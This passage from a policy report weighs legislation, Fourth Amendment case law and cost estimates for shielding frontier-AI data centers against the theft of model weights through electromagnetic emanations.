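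The Act would direct the NSA to write a security "playbook" for the most capable AI systems. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* lists protection of model weights among the playbook's required subjects. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*, the NSA would also visit facilities for its research and produce public versions of its reports to Congress. The NSA could include emanations in the playbook and, if the owner agreed, measure them during a visit. But the bill provides only for guidance, so a developer could decline the visit and ignore the advice.

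Other bills would compel developers to do something, though not to secure a building:

- The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. Reviews would take 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and would look for dangerous capabilities. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.
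- S. 5601, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would make the Defense Department's largest AI suppliers report how they prevent the theft of weights and recertify the information every 90 days. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee after its introduction on September 29, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell Commerce about dangerous incidents, including stolen weights. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reported its introduction in the House. Theft through emanations might leave no trace, so a developer could comply fully and never report it.
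- A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June 2026, would require audits by outside firms twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe. Its security standards would be voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

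The American AI Security Act would be the easiest to extend. It already gives the NSA a compulsory role, defines which models are covered and provides for the agency to receive information about them before release. An amendment could add a review of the buildings that hold the weights. That review would need its own timetable, because 30 days is too short to measure a campus.

Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 expires with the current Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of the next one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. The annual defense bill could move sooner, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI provisions lawmakers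 were trying to attach to it concerned chip exports to China.

### The Fourth Amendment and inspections on site

A statute that sends government specialists into a private building must satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner, but it held that the agency could get a warrant by showing a judge that it had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan, even if it did not suspect a violation.

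The Supreme Court allows warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries, on the theory that people who enter them expect close supervision. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about an auto junkyard, the government must have a substantial interest, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve it. The statute must also limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope, so that it adequately substitutes for a warrant.

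The government's best argument that frontier AI qualifies comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless safety inspections of mines. The Court said an industry can qualify without a long history of regulation, because otherwise a new and very dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be subject to such inspections. If Congress found that stolen weights could help an attacker cause mass casualties, and set up a detailed licensing system, the government could argue that frontier AI is also a new and very dangerous industry.

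Developers would rely on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated despite centuries of rules for innkeepers. The majority said the Court had placed only four industries in that category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It warned against reading the exception so broadly that it displaced the general rule. AI has historically been regulated much less than hotels. Apart from a few recent state laws, most of the duties developers have accepted are voluntary.

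Developers have the better argument under current law, but a statute could impose a review even if they are right. Inspectors use surprise to catch evidence that an owner could hide, and an owner cannot hide the position of a wall or install shielding overnight. The developer could run the machines at low power during the visit, but the review team can prevent that by specifying the test workload. A review by appointment, with a warrant if the developer refuses, would therefore lose very little. *Patel* also requires that an owner be able to take objections to a neutral decision-maker before being penalized for refusing an inspection, so the statute should provide for that.

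Developers might also claim that compulsory access takes their property without compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California took farm owners' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their farms. But it distinguished ordinary government inspections, including those that are a reasonable condition of a license or permit. A short visit closely tied to security should fit that exception more easily than equipment the government leaves permanently in the data halls.

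### Measuring from outside the fence

An agency might try to avoid these problems by parking a van with an antenna on a public road, which would require neither entry nor cooperation. The legal argument for this rests on *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). Dow had refused a second inspection of a plant in Michigan, so the Environmental Protection Agency hired a photographer to take detailed pictures from an aircraft. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, partly because a large industrial site has less privacy than a home. The government could also argue that the radio waves have already left the property and anyone with a receiver can pick them up.

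The developer can first point to a caution in the same opinion, where the Court wrote that a device that penetrated walls to record conversations about trade secrets "would raise very different and far more serious questions." Weights are trade secrets, and the antenna is meant to test whether they can be recovered through a wall. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police had searched a house when they pointed a thermal imager at it from the street, because they learned about the interior using technology that was not in general public use. But the majority relied heavily on the special status of the home, which limits how much the case helps a data center.

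The Court has continued to extend protection against new technology. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 it ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they used a warrant to obtain Google's location data for phones near a crime scene. The case concerned people's movements, so it applies only loosely to a company's machines. It would be more relevant if the antenna could pick up fragments of customers' conversations with a model, in which case electronic surveillance laws might also apply.

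A court might distinguish between measuring a signal's strength and trying to recover data from it. Signal strength shows little more than whether the machines are running, which a visible plume from the cooling towers might also show. Recovering a key or a weight would take the information the developer is protecting. An agency without a warrant would be safest if it recorded only signal strength and kept nothing it could later decode.

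But the agency could learn only a small part of what it needs to know from signal strength at the fence. A reading there could reveal a serious leak, which might help the agency persuade a judge to issue a warrant. A weak reading would not rule out an attack by someone in a maintenance corridor or with access to the power supply, and the agency would have to go inside to check for those.

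## What would a review and its countermeasures cost?

A TEMPEST review of the illustrative campus might cost a few million dollars, while shielding all four data halls might cost tens or hundreds of millions. These are rough estimates, because most published prices are for secure offices. In an existing data center, the largest expense would probably be leaving the machines idle while builders install the shielding.

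### The price of the review

A government construction project does not normally pay for its own CTTA, who works for neither the construction agency nor the contractor (Lynch and Heup, 2024, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, a presentation for Navy builders). Construction records are therefore a poor place to look for the price of a review.

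One can instead estimate the price from staff time, though all of the figures here are assumptions. Eight specialists working for 12 weeks at $200 an hour would cost about $770,000, and travel and equipment might bring the total to $1 million. A review based mainly on drawings could cost $250,000, and one with several visits could cost $3 million.

The developer would also give up machine time. Suppose the campus has 600 racks, each drawing about 167 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, assumes a price of $4 million per rack. At that price, the campus's racks would be worth $2.4 billion. If the developer writes them off over five years and expects a 10% annual return on the purchase price, they cost $720 million a year, or about $2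 million a day.

A hall running a dummy model for the review team does no paid work, so five days of measurements in one hall would cost $2.5 million, more than the specialists would cost. The developer could avoid much of this expense by inviting the team while engineers are testing new racks, before the racks go into service.

### What shielding costs in an office

The most useful government figures come from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014 but separates the cost of shielding from other SCIF costs. Planners start with the price per square foot of an ordinary office building and add a percentage for each security feature. They add 100% if a TEMPEST assessment requires shielding and 30% if it does not, because every SCIF needs soundproofing.

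The difference is 70% of the office price. In the Corps's sample project, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF with a baseline office price of $252.40 per square foot, that comes to $177 per square foot. Shielding also adds about $25 per square foot in security administration costs, which brings the total increase to roughly $200 per square foot in 2012 prices.

Newer figures cover complete SCIFs, including alarms, soundproofing and any shielding. They come from a consultancy (Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors*, 2026), a trade magazine (Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction*) and a vendor (Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price of building*). Vendors and consultants have a commercial interest in the subject, but their ranges overlap.

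Certified equipment is the alternative to shielding a room. The Joint Security Commission (1994), a panel that the defense secretary and the CIA director set up to make security simpler and cheaper, reported in *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* that TEMPEST computers normally cost twice as much as ordinary ones. If that ratio held for AI hardware, certified racks would add $2.4 billion to the cost of the campus. The ratio comes from the era of desktop computers, but it suggests shielding the halls would be far cheaper.

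| Source | Date of price | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Security Commission | 1994 | TEMPEST computers | About double the normal price |
| U.S. Army Corps of Engineers | 2012 | Shielding in a sample SCIF, including security administration | About $200 per square foot |
| Adamo Security | 2024 | A complete SCIF under 200 square feet | $900 to $1,800 per square foot |
| Area Development | 2025 | A complete SCIF | $350 to $1,000 per square foot |
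| Plante Moran | 2026 | A complete SCIF | About $500 per square foot if large; often over $1,000 if small or complex |
| MIRI | 2026 | Parts to limit leakage from eight AI racks | $35,000 to $150,000 |

### Why AI halls may cost more

Floor area is a reasonable basis for pricing an office's shielding, most of which goes into walls and ceilings. An AI hall also has walls and ceilings to shield, but it needs much more power and cooling. If each of the four halls covers 25,000 square feet and draws 25 megawatts, it uses 1,000 watts per square foot, perhaps 100 times as much as an office.

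All of that power has to cross the shield without carrying signals out. Power-line filters can block those signals, but MIRI found the price of filters for such heavy currents hard to estimate because manufacturers make most of them to order, largely by hand. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) notes that an uninterruptible power supply inside the secure perimeter may remove the need for these filters. But a power supply for a 25-megawatt hall takes up a lot of space, which the developer would also have to shield.

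Cooling and optical links cause similar difficulties. Metal pipes and the water inside them can conduct signals. Air has to flow through openings that block radio waves, and each rack has many optical links that need their own openings. MIRI points out that some enclosures already reach about 100 decibels of shielding, the level in the SL5 draft, but that reaching it around AI racks would require complex handling of air, power and fiber.

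MIRI's own design is much cheaper because it accepts some leakage. MIRI wants to stop a data center's owner from secretly running workloads that an international agreement forbids, so it can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second. At that rate, stealing a large model would be impractical, but an attacker who could use the full capacity could extract a 256-bit decryption key in less than a second. Scaling MIRI's estimate to 600 racks puts the cost of parts between $2.6 million and $11 million. The estimate also assumes mass production and leaves out guards and inspections, so this range is best read as a lower bound for a campus where keys must be protected.

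### A worked estimate for the campus

The total cost has four parts:

Total cost = review + (treated area × unit cost) + added operating cost + (days of delay × daily cost of idle capital)

The estimate covers five years. The enclave is one-tenth of a hall, with 2,500 square feet and 15 racks. It might hold the machines that store the weights and manage their decryption keys. Shielding only the enclave would leave the weights on the other racks unshielded, so a CTTA would recommend it only after concluding that those racks leak too little to matter. Every figure in the next table is an assumption.

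| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' work on the review | $250,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Machine time for measurements | One hall for 1 day | One hall for 5 days | Four halls for 5 days |
| Shielding a whole hall, per square foot | $200 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Shielding an enclave, per square foot | $400 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Added operating cost per year, as a share of the shielding cost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
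| Idle time during a retrofit | 15 days | 60 days | 180 days |

The low price for a hall is the Corps's figure, not adjusted for inflation. The central price is Plante Moran's figure for a complete large SCIF, which leaves some allowance for filters and pipes. The high price is three times the central price, in case the power and cooling are as difficult as they appear. Small secure rooms cost more per square foot, so the enclave's price per square foot is twice the hall's. Operating costs include testing the shielding, maintaining doors and filters, and escorting repair workers.

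| Outcome | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with no countermeasures | $0.8 million | $3.5 million | $13 million |
| One shielded enclave, included in the original design | $1.9 million | $6.6 million | $24 million |
| One shielded enclave, added later | $2.6 million | $9.6 million | $33 million |
| Four shielded halls, included in the original design | $23 million | $66 million | $238 million |
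| Four shielded halls, added later | $53 million | $186 million | $598 million |

For four halls added later, the central figure consists of $3.5 million for the review and its machine time, $50 million for shielding, $12.5 million for five years of operation and $120 million for 60 idle days. Working on one hall at a time would keep the rest of the campus running but would not reduce the total, because each hall would still lose 60 days.

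The $186 million total depends most on the length of the shutdown, which alone could move it to anywhere between $96 million and $426 million. The price of shielding alone could move it to between $149 million and $311 million, and doubling the floor area would add about $63 million. The specialists' fee hardly affects the total, so paying more for a better review team would be worthwhile if it could shorten the shutdown by even two days.

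The enclave estimate includes downtime for only the enclave's 15 racks. If builders had to shut off power or cooling to the whole hall for 60 days, the central cost estimate would rise from $9.6 million to about $37 million. The developer should find out which racks share power or cooling with the enclave before concluding that a small enclave is cheaper.

A review could also lead to cheaper countermeasures than an enclave. The Department of Defense says facilities on US military bases normally need only red/black separation, which means keeping equipment and wiring that carry unencrypted national security information away from everything else. Off-base facilities may need more, depending on the review. On the illustrative campus, rerouting a few cables might cost little more than the review.

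### Should the developer build it in or add it later?

In the central case, including the shielding in the original design saves $120 million across four halls, all by avoiding idle time. The saving might be larger, because the estimate uses the same price per square foot for new and existing buildings. Builders can put foil inside a new wall before they finish it, but in an existing hall they may first have to move pipes, cable trays and power equipment.

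Government experience supports early planning. The Department of Defense requires project staff to submit TEMPEST information during preliminary design, when some details are still unknown, to minimize costly changes. Lynch and Heup warn Navy planners not to leave security plans until just before construction, because military construction budgets are locked three years before work starts. *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, a section of the SL5 draft, calls for developers to engineer TEMPEST measures into construction as far as practicable.

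Intelligence agencies now face the cost of radio-frequency shielding in their own facilities. The 2025 revision of the SCIF rules requires shielding in the basic structure of the building, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects many, if not most, existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* describes the shielding as an expensive upgrade.

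Harris and Harris say that no retrofit would be adequate, and an AI security expert and several other specialists told them that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. MIRI believes that retrofits can be cheap, but the two positions are compatible because they concern different levels of protection. An owner can probably reduce leakage in an existing hall at a modest price, but providing 100 decibels of shielding around every rack could cost nearly as much as building a new hall.

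A developer with an existing campus can wait to add shielding until it replaces its accelerators, when the hall will be partly empty anyway. The work would then cause much less idle time, and its cost might approach that of shielding a new building. But the weights would remain exposed until the replacement, which could be years away.

The developer also has to order power filters early, because they can take up to a year to arrive, according to Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*. The wait does no harm if the old hall keeps running in the meantime. But if a new campus had all its racks in place and could not open without the filters, a year's wait would cost about $720 million, more than the highest estimate in the table.

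Approvals can also cause delays. In the Navy's process, Lynch and Heup allow 60 days to approve the concept for a SCIF and 90 to 120 days for its construction security plan. Their chart has question marks instead of a time estimate for the TEMPEST review. A voluntary agreement would not need the SCIF approvals, but it should set a deadline for the CTTA's answer.

### Who would pay?

The legal route affects how the parties divide the bill, though most of the details are negotiable.

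| Route | Who would probably pay for the review | Who would probably pay for countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | The agency | The agency, if the contract allows a direct charge; otherwise the developer, which may recover part through overhead |
| Unclassified contract with an emanations term | The agency, unless the contract requires private testing | As the contract provides |
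| Voluntary agreement | Both sides, mainly through staff time | The developer |
| Export license or foreign investment agreement | The developer, though an agency might supply the CTTA | The developer |
| Federal lease or loan | Negotiable | The developer, possibly with public support |
| New statute | Whoever Congress chooses | Whoever Congress chooses |

A direct charge is the best arrangement for a developer that needs an enclave for one agency's work. The NISPOM no longer provides for direct charges, so the developer should ask the agency for one in writing. The agency can reasonably agree, because the developer would not have built the enclave for its other customers.

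Federal cost rules generally treat countermeasures that benefit several customers as an indirect cost, or overhead. Each contract is then charged in proportion to the benefit it receives. If agencies accounted for 2% of the work in four halls that the developer shielded from the start, their share of the $66 million would be about $1.3 million. The developer would have to recover the rest from commercial customers or accept lower profits.

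Recovering the cost of shielding through overhead is also slow and uncertain. A contractor normally spreads the cost of a building improvement over the improvement's useful life, so an agency that leaves after one year would have paid for only a small part. This accounting mainly affects contracts whose price depends on the contractor's costs. A developer selling a subscription at a fixed commercial price doesn't bill separately for shielding, and competition may prevent it from raising the price.

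Each of the 2025 defense agreements with frontier developers has a maximum of $200 million, and retrofitting four halls would use $186 million of that. An agency that wants the halls shielded would therefore need a separate budget or a developer that already wants the protection.

A subsidy could still be justified, because a developer deciding how much to spend counts its own losses from a theft but has little reason to count the harm a hostile state could do to other people with the model. Public money could pay for the extra protection that harm justifies. The subsidy should depend on a CTTA's recommendation, since a developer might otherwise spend the money on unnecessary shielding.

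### The 1994 argument against routine shielding

The government has wasted money on TEMPEST before. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986) reported estimates that the Defense Department was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it, though nobody knew the total. The military services sometimes bought countermeasures without checking whether they needed them, while some contractors processed classified information without a TEMPEST evaluation. GAO recommended evaluating each case before buying countermeasures.

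The Joint Security Commission argued in 1994 that a foreign government was unlikely to risk collecting emanations inside the United States, because it did not control the surroundings and its operatives would need expertise, a position near the target and considerable time. The commission added that most past compromises had involved insiders with authorized access, and it knew of no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area in the country.

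The commission weighed this small risk against the cost of protection. A review that followed a 1991 CIA inspector general's report suggested that agencies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a vulnerability that was very unlikely to be exploited. Some had installed two or three overlapping layers of protection. At one aerospace company, the price of a renovation rose from $1.5 million to $3 million because two secret US programs wanted separate areas and TEMPEST protection from each other.

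The commission recommended that agencies use domestic countermeasures only in response to specific threat data and with approval from the department or agency head. It still considered spot checks prudent and wanted TEMPEST to remain part of the risk assessment for specially protected information. Its argument therefore counts against shielding the campus by default but gives some support to reviewing it. In 1999, the follow-up panel, Joint Security Commission II, reported that the 1993 TEMPEST instruction had drastically reduced domestic countermeasures.

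### What has changed since 1994?

Supporters of a review can reply that the threat and the target have changed. The commission itself reported that some agencies expected technical advances to create new vulnerabilities. Researchers have since measured leakage from AI hardware that did not exist then, and Harris and Harris believe foreign services are well ahead of the public research.

Government policy has also moved back toward shielding. In January 2023 the Navy made radio-frequency countermeasures mandatory for all new Navy and Marine Corps SCIFs, which Lynch and Heup attribute to increased vulnerabilities and threats from emerging technology. The revised SCIF rules followed two years later. These changes are good evidence that security officials no longer accept the commission's conclusion for intelligence facilities. They are weaker evidence about commercial AI, because SCIFs hold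 classified information and their shielding also blocks signals from hidden transmitters and phones.

The target's value is the stronger part of the reply. An eavesdropper outside an office in 1994 might have collected one day's documents, whereas a key to a frontier model could decrypt a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. But the practical obstacles the commission described remain. A foreign service would still have to keep people or equipment near an American building for a long time and obtain the encrypted file.

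This break-even calculation assumes that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, or a total of $10 billion including harm to the public. Shielding is worth its central cost estimate if it lowers the chance of a theft over five years by at least the following number of percentage points.

| Countermeasure | If a theft costs $1 billion | If a theft costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave, added later | 1.0 | 0.1 |
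| Four halls, included in the original design | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Four halls, added later | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Reductions of this size are plausible only once the developer has closed the easier routes to the weights. Even then, retrofitting four halls is hard to justify by the developer's own losses alone, because eavesdropping alone would have to create a risk of at least 18.6%.

A review can spare a developer unnecessary construction, though it does not itself stop theft. For a developer that would otherwise spend $66 million on shielded halls, a $3.5 million review saves money on average if it has at least a 6% chance of showing that the developer can safely leave out the shielding. A developer that does not plan to build shielding gets less from a review.

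### Would the money do more elsewhere?

The money for shielding could instead go to other ways of protecting the weights. Over five years, the $66 million for four new halls would pay for about 33 security engineers, assuming each costs $400,000 a year. They could reduce the number of people with access to the weights, watch for unusual copying and keep decryption keys in hardened devices. These measures address theft by insiders and hackers, for which there is much more evidence than for theft through emanations.

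An enclave would cost $9.6 million, less than half of the $21.1 million that the Defense Department expects a larger company to spend on initial engineering for CMMC Level 3. The enclave is not a substitute for CMMC Level 3, because the two protect against different attacks, but its cost is within the range of what companies already pay for security.

Some physical weaknesses are even cheaper to fix. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attacker could destroy a key component of a data center for less than $20,000, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Another operator said that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack. These additions would not keep the weights secret, but they could help avoid six months of downtime, which would cost the illustrative developer about $360 million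 at $2 million a day. It would be sensible to pay for them before shielding any halls.
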